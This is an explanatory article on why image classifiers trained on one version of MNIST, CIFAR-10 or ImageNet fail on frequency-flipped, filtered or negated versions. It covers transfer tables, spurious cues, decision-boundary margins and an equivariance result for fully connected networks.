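# Why image classifiers trained on one version of MNIST or CIFAR-10 fail on other versions, and what this says about spurious cues

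## The datasets, the transformations and how transfer is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, based on its pixel values. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. Training gradually adjusts these weights using pictures with known labels. Researchers then score the network on pictures held back from training, and usually treat a high score as evidence that it can recognise digits, cats or ships.

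That evidence looks weaker when researchers systematically change the held-back pictures. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10. The network labelled 90% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but after the researchers swapped the coarse and fine detail in those photographs, it labelled only 10% correctly, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The swap loses no information, because repeating it restores every photograph.

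### The datasets and the networks

MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with light strokes on a dark background. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. MNIST has 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, and each has another 10,000 for testing. Both are small enough for a research group to train dozens of networks on many altered copies, which is largely why this literature relies on them.

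Chance is the accuracy of random guessing. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, it is exactly 10%. A network that gives the same answer to every picture also scores 10%, so a chance score doesn't show whether the network's answers varied. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so chance is about 0.1%. The German traffic-sign set GTSRB has 43 classes of unequal size, and Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) put chance for it at about 3.8% in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*. SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, has ten classes.

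Nearly all the networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels wide, over the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. LeNet-5, which Hosseini and colleagues trained on MNIST, has three such layers with 5 × 5 filters, followed by two layers that combine their output into ten scores, one per digit. ResNet-18 is deeper and has extra connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

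### An image as a sum of waves

Most of the transformations act on a picture's spatial frequencies. Any row of pixels is a sum of wave patterns: a flat one (the average brightness), a slow one that goes from light to dark once across the row, and so on up to a pattern that alternates from each pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, computes how much of each wave the row contains. For a row of n pixels x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the amount of wave k is

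cₖ = sₖ · Σᵢ xᵢ cos(π(2i + 1)k / 2n), with s₀ = √(1/n) and sₖ = √(2/n) for every other k.

These amounts are the coefficients, and there are as many of them as pixels. Multiplying each wave by its coefficient and adding the results gives back the row exactly. With this scaling, the transform also preserves energy, meaning that the squared coefficients and the squared pixel values have the same sum. In *Benchmarking Neural Image Compression with DCT-Based Spectral Diagnostics*, Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2026) use this property to track where image-compression software moves energy between frequencies.

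For a whole image, the computer applies the formula along the rows and then down the columns. This gives a square array of coefficients, with the coarsest pattern at the top left and the finest at the bottom right. Colour images have one array for each of the red, green and blue channels.

In ordinary photographs, most of the energy in this array is in the coarse and middle waves, which is why one can discard much of the fine detail and still see the object. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) cites the known rule that a wave's power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its frequency.

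### The transformations

The **negative** of an image replaces every brightness value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x. A light handwritten 7 on a dark background becomes a dark 7 on a light background, and its edges stay in the same place. In the image's Fourier transform, the average brightness changes, while every other coefficient changes sign but keeps its magnitude.

**Low-pass filter.** The fine-wave coefficients become zero and the coarse ones stay, which blurs the picture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues keep the 16 × 16 block at the top left of CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 array, a quarter of the coefficients. Jo and Bengio use a close relative of the DCT, the Fourier transform, and arrange its output with the zero frequency in the middle. Their mask keeps every coefficient within a radius r of that centre:

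M(i, j) = 1 if the distance from (i, j) to the centre is at most r, and 0 otherwise.

The low-pass filter has a radius of r = 11 for CIFAR-10 and r = 4.25 for SVHN. On a 32 × 32 grid, it keeps about 37% of the coefficients for CIFAR-10 and about 6% for SVHN, so it blurs the SVHN images much more.

A **high-pass filter** removes the coarse coefficients and keeps the fine ones. Smooth areas flatten out, leaving mostly edges and texture. For MNIST, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues remove the 14 × 14 block at the top left of the 28 × 28 array. This leaves three quarters of the coefficients but removes the ones that usually contain most of the energy.

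The row (1, 1, 9, 9), which has one sharp edge, illustrates both filters. Its coefficients are roughly (10, −7.4, 0, 3.1). Keeping only the first two gives the row (0.2, 3, 7, 9.8), which turns the step into a ramp. Keeping only the last two gives (0.8, −2, 2, −0.8), a ripple that is strongest at the edge. The two filtered rows add up to the original.

**Random frequency mask.** Jo and Bengio also delete coefficients at random, each with probability 0.1. They draw the mask once and apply it to every image. The mask differs between the colour channels, so some masks shift the colours noticeably. The images also show faint patterned artefacts, many of them in the background.

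**Frequency flip.** The computer takes the DCT, reverses the array of coefficients from left to right and from top to bottom, and transforms back:

x′ = DCT⁻¹(flip(DCT(x))).

Reversing the order of the coefficients applies the coarsest wave's coefficient to the finest wave, and vice versa. For example, a uniform row of four pixels, (5, 5, 5, 5), contains only the flat wave. Its coefficient is √(1/4) × 20 = 10 and the others are zero, so the coefficients are (10, 0, 0, 0). Reversing them gives (0, 0, 0, 10), which is ten units of the finest wave. Transforming back gives roughly (2.7, −6.5, 6.5, −2.7). The squares still add up to 100, but the uniform grey has been replaced by values that change sign from each pixel to the next. Reversing the new row's coefficients gives (10, 0, 0, 0) again, and transforming back restores the row of fives.

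In a whole photograph, the same change turns skies, walls and shaded surfaces, which consist mostly of slow waves, into pixel-scale texture. Some values fall outside the normal brightness range, as −6.5 does here, so the picture needs rescaling before a screen can show it.

In this literature, "flipped" refers to the order of the frequencies, and is easy to mistake for inverted pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 10, inverting the pixel values of (5, 5, 5, 5) leaves the row unchanged, while the frequency flip gives the alternating row above. The term does not mean a mirror image either, although Jo and Bengio's training procedure also includes "horizontal flips", which do mirror the image.

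### Two senses of "label-preserving"

All these versions keep the labels of the original images. One justification is that a person looking at the altered picture would still give it the same label. Hosseini and colleagues argue this for negatives, because edges survive and the classes of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are distinct enough to tell apart without relying on brightness. They add that the argument may fail for a dataset like ImageNet, which has many closely related classes. Jo and Bengio likewise consider a transformation fair only if people can still recognise the images. They left MNIST out of their experiments because its digits become hard to recognise after Fourier filtering, so whether a given kind of transformation preserves labels can depend on the dataset.

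The other justification is mathematical. If a transformation has an exact inverse, the altered picture contains all the information in the original, so the label can in principle be recovered even if no one can see it. The frequency flip is justified this way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues designed it to test whether a network's sensitivity changes to match the data when the frequencies are moved, and they did not ask people to label the flipped pictures.

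| Version | Exactly reversible? | Readable to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | Yes, for digits and for classes as distinct as CIFAR-10's |
| Low-pass | No | Yes, if the filter is mild |
| High-pass | No | Depends on the dataset and the cut-off |
| Random frequency mask | No | Yes, at the 10% deletion rate |
| Frequency flip | Yes | No evidence that they are |

A network that fails on pictures people can still read differs from people in some way that needs explaining. Failure doesn't imply this when the transformation is merely reversible, because a person might fail on those pictures too.

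### Reading a transfer table

To measure transfer, researchers train one network on each version of a dataset and test every network on every version. The results go into a table with the training version in the rows and the test version in the columns. Here is a small one, with figures from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues for ResNet-18:

| Trained on | Tested on original CIFAR-10 | Tested on low-pass CIFAR-10 |
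|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 90.05% | 46.99% |
| Low-pass CIFAR-10 | 85.47% | 84.77% |

In the diagonal cells, training and test images come from the same version, so accuracy there measures how learnable that version is. The off-diagonal cells measure transfer. Along the first row, accuracy drops 43 percentage points, to 46.99%, when the test images are blurred. Part of that drop may arise because blurred images are harder for every network, including one trained on them. But in the same column, a network trained on blurred images reaches 84.77%, so most of the drop reflects the mismatch between training and test images rather than a lack of information in the blurred ones.

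The transfer ratio puts this comparison on a scale that also allows for guessing. It is not a standard measure in the field, just a convenient way to compare tables:

transfer ratio = (accuracy on the new version − chance) / (accuracy of a network trained on that version − chance).

A ratio of 0 means chance performance on a version that a network can learn, and 1 means no loss compared with training on that version directly. For a network trained on original images and tested on low-pass images, the ratio is (46.99 − 10) / (84.77 − 10), or about 0.49, so it keeps roughly half of the above-chance accuracy it could have reached by training on low-pass images. In the opposite direction the ratio is about 0.94, so transfer need not be symmetric.

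A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes will score within about 0.6 points of 10% on 10,000 test images 95% of the time, so an accuracy of 9.9% or 10.5% is not evidence that a classifier does worse or better than guessing.

Jo and Bengio's tables list errors, which must also be converted to accuracies (a 7% error is 93% accuracy). Their summary figure, the "generalization gap", is the largest difference in accuracy between test versions for one trained network. It does not correct for chance or for how hard each version is.

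### Spurious cues, shortcuts and surface regularities

A common explanation of failed transfer is that the network relied on the wrong features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes this idea by defining a correlation between a feature and the label as spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task as its designers intend it. In the survey's running example, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Water in the background predicts "waterbird" quite well in the dataset, but it is a spurious cue because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird.

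A shortcut is a decision rule that depends on a cue, which is a property of the data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on the usual test set but fails under changed conditions. They built a toy example to show how shortcuts arise. Their training images showed stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. A test set from the same source could not show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had relied on position.

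The inference works there because moving a star doesn't change its shape. A frequency flip does change the outlines of objects, along with everything else, so even a network that relied entirely on shape could fail on it.

Jo and Bengio use "surface statistical regularity" to mean image statistics, such as the distribution of energy over frequencies, that training and test images share regardless of what they depict. The term is broader than "cue" because such a regularity need not predict any label by itself. They hypothesize that networks learn superficial cues that work only while these statistics stay the same, and that these cues are enough for high test scores without any understanding of the objects.

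A spurious cue can still be useful for prediction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the phase of the moon, yet one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night.

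Bell and Wang also surveyed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious", and only 4% used the causal definition from statistics. In 44% of the papers, it meant that a correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it (a paper could fall into several categories). The same cue can be spurious by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, a texture too faint for people to notice might distinguish cats in every photograph anyone is likely to take. This cue would generalise to new data but still be spurious by the last definition, because a person would not use it.

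## Training on one version and testing on the others: frequency-flipped and filtered images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wanted to find out where a network's decision boundaries lie and how the training data determine their position. A decision boundary is the set of images at which a network's answer switches from one class to another. The researchers altered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in known ways, trained a network on each version and checked where the boundaries ended up. Although measuring transfer between versions was not their aim, they also tested each network on the other versions of its dataset and put the results in an appendix.

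### The networks and their training

For MNIST they trained LeNet and ResNet-18, and for CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 (a plain stack of 19 layers) and DenseNet-121 (121 layers, with many extra connections that pass earlier layers' output directly to later ones). For the original ImageNet they downloaded three networks that others had trained, and for flipped ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 themselves.

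The networks trained for 30 passes through the images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. The researchers copied their settings from entries to a fast-training competition, where the settings had worked well on ordinary images, and did not tune them for the altered versions. They also stopped the flipped ImageNet run after 68 of 90 planned passes to save computing time. The scores on altered versions may therefore understate what the same networks could reach.

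### Flipped images: learnable, but with almost no transfer

Here are the results for CIFAR-10. The numbers in parentheses are transfer ratios.

| Trained on | Network | Tested on original | Tested on flipped | Tested on low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 10.63% (0.01) | 61.40% (0.69) |
| Original | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 10.00% (0.00) | 46.99% (0.49) |
| Original | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 10.30% (0.00) | 27.45% (0.22) |
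| Flipped | VGG-19 | 10.77% (0.01) | 87.42% | 10.79% (0.01) |
| Flipped | ResNet-18 | 9.91% (0.00) | 88.67% | 9.97% (0.00) |
| Flipped | DenseNet-121 | 9.98% (0.00) | 91.19% | 10.00% (0.00) |
| Low-pass | VGG-19 | 85.16% (0.95) | 10.52% (0.01) | 84.81% |
| Low-pass | ResNet-18 | 85.47% (0.94) | 10.45% (0.01) | 84.77% |
| Low-pass | DenseNet-121 | 89.67% (0.96) | 10.45% (0.01) | 88.51% |

When a network is trained on flipped images and tested on another version, or the reverse, its accuracy is always within a percentage point of the 10% expected from guessing. Yet networks trained and tested on flipped images score only 1.4 to 2 percentage points lower than networks trained and tested on ordinary photographs, even with untuned settings. So a standard network can learn what it needs from flipped images, and the failure comes from the mismatch between training and test images.

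The result is the same on ImageNet, a larger dataset. The ResNet-50 trained on flipped images scores 68.12% on them, and the downloaded ResNet-50 scores 76.15% on the originals. On each other's test sets, they score 0.184% and 0.292% respectively. A score of 0.292% is 146 correct answers on the 50,000 validation images. Guessing would give about 50, so luck alone doesn't explain the score, but the transfer ratio is still only 0.003. The other two downloaded networks, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, score 0.106% and 0.22% on flipped images.

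On MNIST there are some exceptions:

| Trained on | Network | Tested on original | Tested on flipped | Tested on high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | LeNet | 99.35% | 18.73% (0.10) | 44.09% (0.38) |
| Original | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 11.88% (0.02) | 15.73% (0.06) |
| Flipped | LeNet | 10.52% (0.01) | 99.34% | 9.87% (0.00) |
| Flipped | ResNet-18 | 16.59% (0.07) | 99.52% | 11.23% (0.01) |
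| High-pass | LeNet | 96.35% (0.97) | 42.36% (0.36) | 98.65% |
| High-pass | ResNet-18 | 88.38% (0.88) | 21.48% (0.13) | 98.71% |

MNIST's test set has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a network that always answered "1" would score 11.35%. Scores near 11% or 12% are therefore little evidence of transfer, but 18.73% and 16.59% are clearly above that baseline. LeNet transfers partially from high-pass digits to flipped ones, scoring 42.36%, a result Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues do not discuss. Both versions have most of their energy in fine waves, which may partly explain the transfer. It can't fully explain it, because LeNet does no better than guessing when trained on flipped digits and tested on high-pass ones.

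The study did not test whether people could read the flipped images, and a network's high score does not show that they could. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered pictures. The networks reached 50% accuracy on pictures with only very fine detail left, using patterns that people can hardly see unless the brightness is rescaled. Accuracy still exceeded 30% when only very coarse detail was left and the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour.

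### Filtered images: transfer in one direction

With filtering, by contrast, networks trained on low-pass CIFAR-10, which is blurred to remove fine detail, score 0.35 to 1.16 points higher on the original test images than on blurred ones. Networks trained on the originals lose between 28 and 66 points when tested on blurred images.

MNIST shows the same asymmetry with a high-pass filter. LeNet transfers from high-pass digits to ordinary digits with a ratio of 0.97, but in the other direction the ratio is only 0.38. For ResNet-18 the ratios are 0.88 and 0.06. On both datasets, networks transfer fairly well from the version with less information to the version with more, but much less well in reverse. Which end of the spectrum the filter removes doesn't seem to matter much.

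The size of the loss depends heavily on the architecture. On low-pass CIFAR-10, VGG-19 keeps 69% of the above-chance accuracy it could have had, ResNet-18 keeps 49% and DenseNet-121 keeps 22%. This reverses their ranking on ordinary test images, where DenseNet-121 does best. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, and the table gives only one score per cell, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary if the researchers retrained the networks. Retraining is very unlikely to turn 90% into 10%, so this doesn't cast doubt on the flipped results. But a second DenseNet-121 might well score some distance from 27%, so the exact gaps between architectures are uncertain.

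Results also depend on the dataset and filter. *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency Information* (2020) reports a similar test on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. A network trained on unfiltered images scored about 59% to 66% on low-pass test images, but only 2% to 6% on high-pass ones. Filter strength also varies, with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues blurring CIFAR-10 more than Jo and Bengio did.

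These losses need more explanation than the flipped results do, because people can probably still recognise the low-pass filtered photographs. *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper on the same experiments, describes the filter's effect as barely perceptible. That description is based on the researchers' impression of samples, not on a measurement of how well people label them.

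### Measuring how far away the boundaries are

To explain the asymmetry, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how much they had to change an image, using only waves of a given fineness, before the network changed its answer. They call this distance the margin. For an image x, a network F and a set of permitted changes S, it is

margin of x in S = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that δ is in S and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x),

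where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A small margin means that the network is sensitive to that kind of change. A very large one means that it practically ignores it.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers took the 8 × 8 block of lowest-frequency coefficients at the top left of the DCT array and searched for the smallest change to those coefficients alone that altered the network's prediction. The size of that change is the margin. They then moved the block two steps down the diagonal and searched again, continuing until they reached the highest frequencies. Repeating this for 1,000 test images gave them a distribution of margins for each frequency band.

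An exact search would take far too long, so they used an algorithm called DeepFool. It treats the network as if it were linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that simplified network, and repeats until the real network's answer changes. The result is an estimate, because the algorithm may miss a smaller change.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. Each of 10,000 data points had 100 coordinates, one of which determined the class while the other 99 were random noise. They rotated the data at random so that the informative direction did not line up with any single input coordinate, then trained a network with ten hidden layers on it. The median distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within a random set of three directions at right angles to it. The network therefore separated the classes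 along the informative direction and was nearly insensitive to the noise.

The trained classifier was not completely indifferent to the noise directions, and a simple linear classifier shows why. Suppose it starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step, which adds up label × input over 10,000 training points. Labels are +1 or −1, and the informative coordinate is 5 times the label, so every point contributes 5 and the weight becomes 10,000 × 5 = 50,000. On a noise coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a weight of typically √10,000 = 100. The margin in a direction is inversely proportional to the weight there, so the classifier is about 500 times less sensitive to a noise direction than to the informative one. More training data would increase this ratio, but it would remain finite for any finite dataset.

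On real images, the networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins for coarse waves and large ones for fine waves. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had roughly similar margins across the spectrum, which suggests they use both coarse and fine detail.

The flip was designed to test whether the insensitivity to fine waves came from the convolutional networks or from the data. If the architecture or training procedure caused it, it should persist after the flip. Instead, for MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the fine waves, where the flip had put the originally coarse content. For CIFAR-10, the flip made little visible difference because the margins were already fairly even.

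The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) takes this as a sign that the architecture also has some influence, since the margins for coarse waves never become as large as those for fine ones.

The same measurements suggest why the flip lowers accuracy so much on MNIST and ImageNet. A network trained on the originals depends mainly on the coarse coefficients. In a flipped image, those positions hold the weak values of the finest waves, which had little effect on the network's output in the original images. The strong coarse values move to the positions where the network is least sensitive.

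### Why adding detail does less harm than removing it

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that training creates decision boundaries only along features that help separate the training classes. Fine detail helps separate the classes in ordinary CIFAR-10, so a network trained on it has boundaries in the high-frequency bands, and removing fine detail from an image may move the image across one. Low-pass images contain no fine detail, so a network trained on them has no boundaries nearby for an image to cross when the detail is restored.

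An invented classifier with two features and two classes makes this concrete. Images of class A have fine detail 0 and coarse detail −1, while images of class B have fine detail 2 and coarse detail +1. The classifier computes

score = fine + 0.2 × coarse − 1

and answers B if the score is positive and A if it is negative. A filter then sets the fine detail to 0.

| Image | Fine | Coarse | Score | Answer |
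|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0 | −1 | −1.2 | A |
| B, original | 2 | +1 | +1.2 | B |
| A, filtered | 0 | −1 | −1.2 | A |
| B, filtered | 0 | +1 | −0.8 | A (wrong) |

The classifier labels every original image correctly, but after filtering it puts every image in class A and scores 50%, which is chance for two classes. The coarse detail still separates the classes perfectly, but the classifier gives it too little weight. Filtering sets the fine detail to 0, a value this classifier has learned to associate with class A, so removing the detail pushes the prediction toward class A rather than leaving it neutral.

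An original B image has a score of 1.2, so lowering its fine detail by 1.2 is enough to reach the boundary, and the filter lowers it by 2. The margin along the coarse feature is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6, so the classifier is barely sensitive to changes in that feature.

Only coarse detail varies in the filtered images, so a classifier trained on them learns a rule such as "answer B if coarse detail is positive". This rule is also right on the originals because it does not use fine detail. The transfer ratio is therefore 1 from filtered to original images, but 0 from original to filtered.

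The example also suggests how networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images can differ so much on filtered ones. If the weight on coarse detail rises from 0.2 to 1.5, the classifier still gets every original right, with scores of −2.5 and +2.5, but a filtered B image now scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is also correct. VGG-19 may similarly rely more on coarse detail than DenseNet-121 does, although nobody has shown that this is why they differ on filtered images.

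Real networks don't match this account exactly. When a network trained on high-pass MNIST is tested on ordinary MNIST, the test images regain the coarse waves that contain most of their energy. This change is big enough that even a large margin may not absorb all of it. ResNet-18 loses about 10 points in this direction and LeNet about 2, much less than in the opposite direction but not negligible.

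### Removing and restoring features during training

If boundaries depend on features in the training data, removing a feature should remove the boundaries that depend on it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by training DenseNet-121 on low-pass CIFAR-10. The network had very large margins in the fine bands, where a network trained on ordinary images had small ones. It scored 89.67% on ordinary test images, compared with 93.03% for the ordinary network. When they trained the ordinary network a little further on low-pass images alone, its margins in the fine bands also became very large, and it scored 90.79%.

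Modas later found a similar drop with ResNet-18, whose accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.4% to 91.1% after low-pass training. But its average accuracy on images with 15 common kinds of distortion rose from 72.5% to 79.8%. The pattern of gains and losses fits the explanation quite well. Low-pass training helped most with distortions that disturb fine detail, such as glass blur (from 51.0% to 85.3%) and pixelation (from 73.9% to 90.1%). Accuracy fell with fog (from 88.0% to 81.2%) and reduced contrast (from 76.1% to 68.8%), which also affect the coarse content that the network now had to rely on. Modas warns that the overall benefit may be specific to CIFAR-10, because networks trained on ImageNet are already fairly insensitive to fine waves.

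The clearest demonstration is an experiment on forgetting. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained one DenseNet-121 in three stages, using low-pass CIFAR-10 images and a strict high-pass version that kept only the finest quarter of the coefficients.

| Stage | Training images | Accuracy on low-pass | Accuracy on high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-pass and high-pass | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| 2 | Low-pass only, 30 more passes | 87.81% | 10.01% |
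| 3 | Low-pass and high-pass, 30 more passes | 86.10% | 59.11% |

The margins changed with the accuracies. Margins in the fine bands were small after the first stage, very large after the second, and small again after the third.

The disappearance of those boundaries in the second stage is surprising, because they were not stopping the network from classifying low-pass images, on which it already scored 86.59%. In a linear classifier like the invented one above, further training on filtered images would have barely changed the weight on fine detail, because each adjustment to a weight is proportional to the value of its feature, and the fine-detail feature is now always 0. The deep network nevertheless lost its sensitivity to fine detail, and with it all its ability to label high-pass images. So a boundary seems to last only while the training images contain the features that support it.

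The recovery in the third stage is weaker evidence. Thirty passes is more than half the number the researchers used to train a CIFAR-10 network from scratch, so the network may have learned the high-pass images afresh.

When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reviewers questioned how far these experiments establish a cause. One reviewer thought the link between useful features and small margins was "only tenuously substantiated". The same reviewer asked whether DeepFool's errors might depend on how useful a feature is, which would make the measured margins misleading. The researchers' reply mostly settled the first concern, but the reviewer still thought other factors could be involved. Another reviewer objected that, for real images, the study had looked only at directions defined by the DCT. These doubts apply to the explanation of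 the asymmetry and not to the asymmetry itself, because the transfer tables do not depend on DeepFool.

### Which of the useful features a network picks

Even if this account is right, it is incomplete. Networks trained on high-pass MNIST reach nearly 99% accuracy, so the fine detail in those digits is almost enough to identify them. Yet networks trained on ordinary MNIST have large margins in the high-frequency bands, which means they hardly use that detail. Separating the classes is apparently necessary for a boundary to form along a feature, but it is not sufficient.

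In another artificial dataset from the study, two features each separated the two classes perfectly. One was simple but faint, with the value +ε for one class and −ε for the other. The other was strong but complicated, with the classes alternating in stripes 10 units apart. When ε was below 0.2, the network relied almost entirely on the stripes. Above 0.5, it suddenly switched to the faint feature and ignored the stripes. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, so an ordinary test could not have revealed the switch.

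CIFAR-10 presents the opposite puzzle to MNIST, because its networks use fine detail even though they could do without it and lose only a few points of accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say in their workshop paper that they cannot explain why. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jiménez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) attribute the useful fine detail to aliasing, the false patterns that can appear when someone shrinks a large picture without first smoothing it. They credit this finding to the original study, but its experiments show only that the networks use the fine detail, not where it came from.

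Another result in the same paper hints that adversarial training can make networks rely less on this detail. This method continually alters the training images by small amounts chosen to cause mistakes. With a strong form of it, a relative of ResNet-18 reached 80.9% on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on the low-pass version, a drop of 0.6 points, compared with about 5 for the ordinarily trained ResNet-18. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that adversarial training increased margins most in the fine bands, even though the alterations to the training images were mostly coarse.

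## What theory predicts when a transformation loses no information

A classifier can score near chance on flipped images even if its rule is exactly the one that defines the label, so this kind of failure does not show that a network relied on spurious cues. Suppose every image is a row of four pixels, either (9, 9, 1, 1) or (1, 1, 9, 9), and the label is the lighter side. The classifier adds the two left pixels, subtracts the two right ones, and outputs "left" if the result is positive.

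| Row | Left minus right | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 9, 1, 1) | 16 | left |
| (1, 1, 9, 9) | −16 | right |
| First row flipped: (4.9, −11.8, 1.3, −0.5) | −7.7 | right (wrong) |
| Second row flipped: (0.5, −1.3, 11.8, −4.9) | −7.7 | right |

The rule depends only on the second and fourth frequency coefficients. The flip replaces these with the third and first, which are the same for both rows, so both flipped rows get the same score and accuracy falls to chance, 50%. A classifier trained on the flipped rows would still do well, because they are easy to tell apart, for example by their second pixel.

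### The equivariance result

In *Why are convolutional nets more sample-efficient than fully-connected nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved a general result about such transformations for fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel. The input to such a network is just a list x of d numbers.

An orthogonal map g is a linear map that preserves dot products, so g(x)·g(z) = x·z for any two images x and z. It rotates or reflects the d-dimensional space of images, which is different from turning a picture on its side. The frequency flip is orthogonal because the DCT and the reordering of its coefficients both preserve dot products.

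Training starts from random weights, so the same data can produce different classifiers. Let A(data) be the random classifier that results. The starting weights are rotation-symmetric if applying an orthogonal map to each first-layer unit's weights leaves their probability distribution unchanged. Independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and equal variance have this property. The result is then

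A(transformed data) = A(original data) ∘ g⁻¹, in distribution.

The right-hand side means "undo g, then apply a classifier trained on the originals". "In distribution" means both sides produce each possible classifier with the same probability, although two runs may produce different classifiers.

The proof is short for a linear model, which gives an image the score w·x. To reduce the squared error, gradient descent repeatedly replaces w with

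w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label and η the step size. Now start a second run from g(w) and train it on the images g(xᵢ). Since g(w)·g(xᵢ) = w·xᵢ, the errors in brackets are the same as before, and the second run moves to

g(w) − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) g(xᵢ) = g(w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ).

After one step, the second run's weights are therefore g applied to the first run's weights, and the same argument applies to every later step. On a transformed test image, the second model's score is g(w)·g(x) = w·x, the same as the first model's score on the original. The second run started from g applied to the first run's starting weights, but if the initialization is rotation-symmetric, both starting points have the same distribution.

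*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument for logistic regression, whose loss also depends on the images only through their dot products with the weights. Because the two runs match at every step, they still match if training stops early.

In a deep network, only the first layer receives the pixels directly. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives a proof by induction for any network whose first layer is fully connected, whatever its depth or width. If the first-layer weights rotate along with the images, that layer's output doesn't change, so the later layers receive the same inputs and the same updates.

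### Which training methods qualify

Li and colleagues show that the result holds with momentum and with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It does not hold in general for Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. Adam's steps depend on the choice of coordinates, so with a suitable random start it is equivariant only to reordering the pixels and changing their signs. According to *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), independent starting weights are enough for equivariance to reordering, sign changes also require a symmetric distribution, and general rotations require a Gaussian one.

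These conditions can matter in practice. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained a small network on two-dimensional points from overlapping clusters. Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible. After they rotated the data by π/32 radians, less than six degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one gradient descent learned. Gradient descent's boundary rotates with the data.

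### What follows for flipped images

Let h be a classifier trained on the original images, and let g be the flip. A network trained on flipped images has the same distribution as h ∘ g⁻¹. Its prediction for a flipped test image g(x) therefore has the same distribution as h(g⁻¹(g(x))) = h(x). A fully connected network that meets the conditions therefore learns flipped images as well as the originals, apart from random variation between runs.

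The transfer accuracies must match too:

- A network trained on originals gives a flipped image the answer h(g(x)).
- A network trained on flipped images gives an original the answer h(g⁻¹(x)), which is also h(g(x)), because the flip is its own inverse.

The two off-diagonal cells of the transfer table therefore have the same distribution. They could differ for a transformation that does not undo itself when applied twice, such as a random reordering of pixels, though the diagonal cells would still match.

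These results don't depend on which cues the network learned. A network that had learned the true shape of every object would satisfy the same equations as one that relied entirely on background texture. The equations require transfer accuracy to be the same in both directions, but they don't determine how high it is.

To see why it might be low, it helps to look at what the network's answer depends on. Li and colleagues show that, for a given training set, an equivariant method's answer on a new image depends only on the dot products between that image and the training images. In terms of DCT coefficients, the dot product of an original row z and a flipped row g(x) is

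z·g(x) = Σₖ cₖ(z) cₙ₋₁₋ₖ(x).

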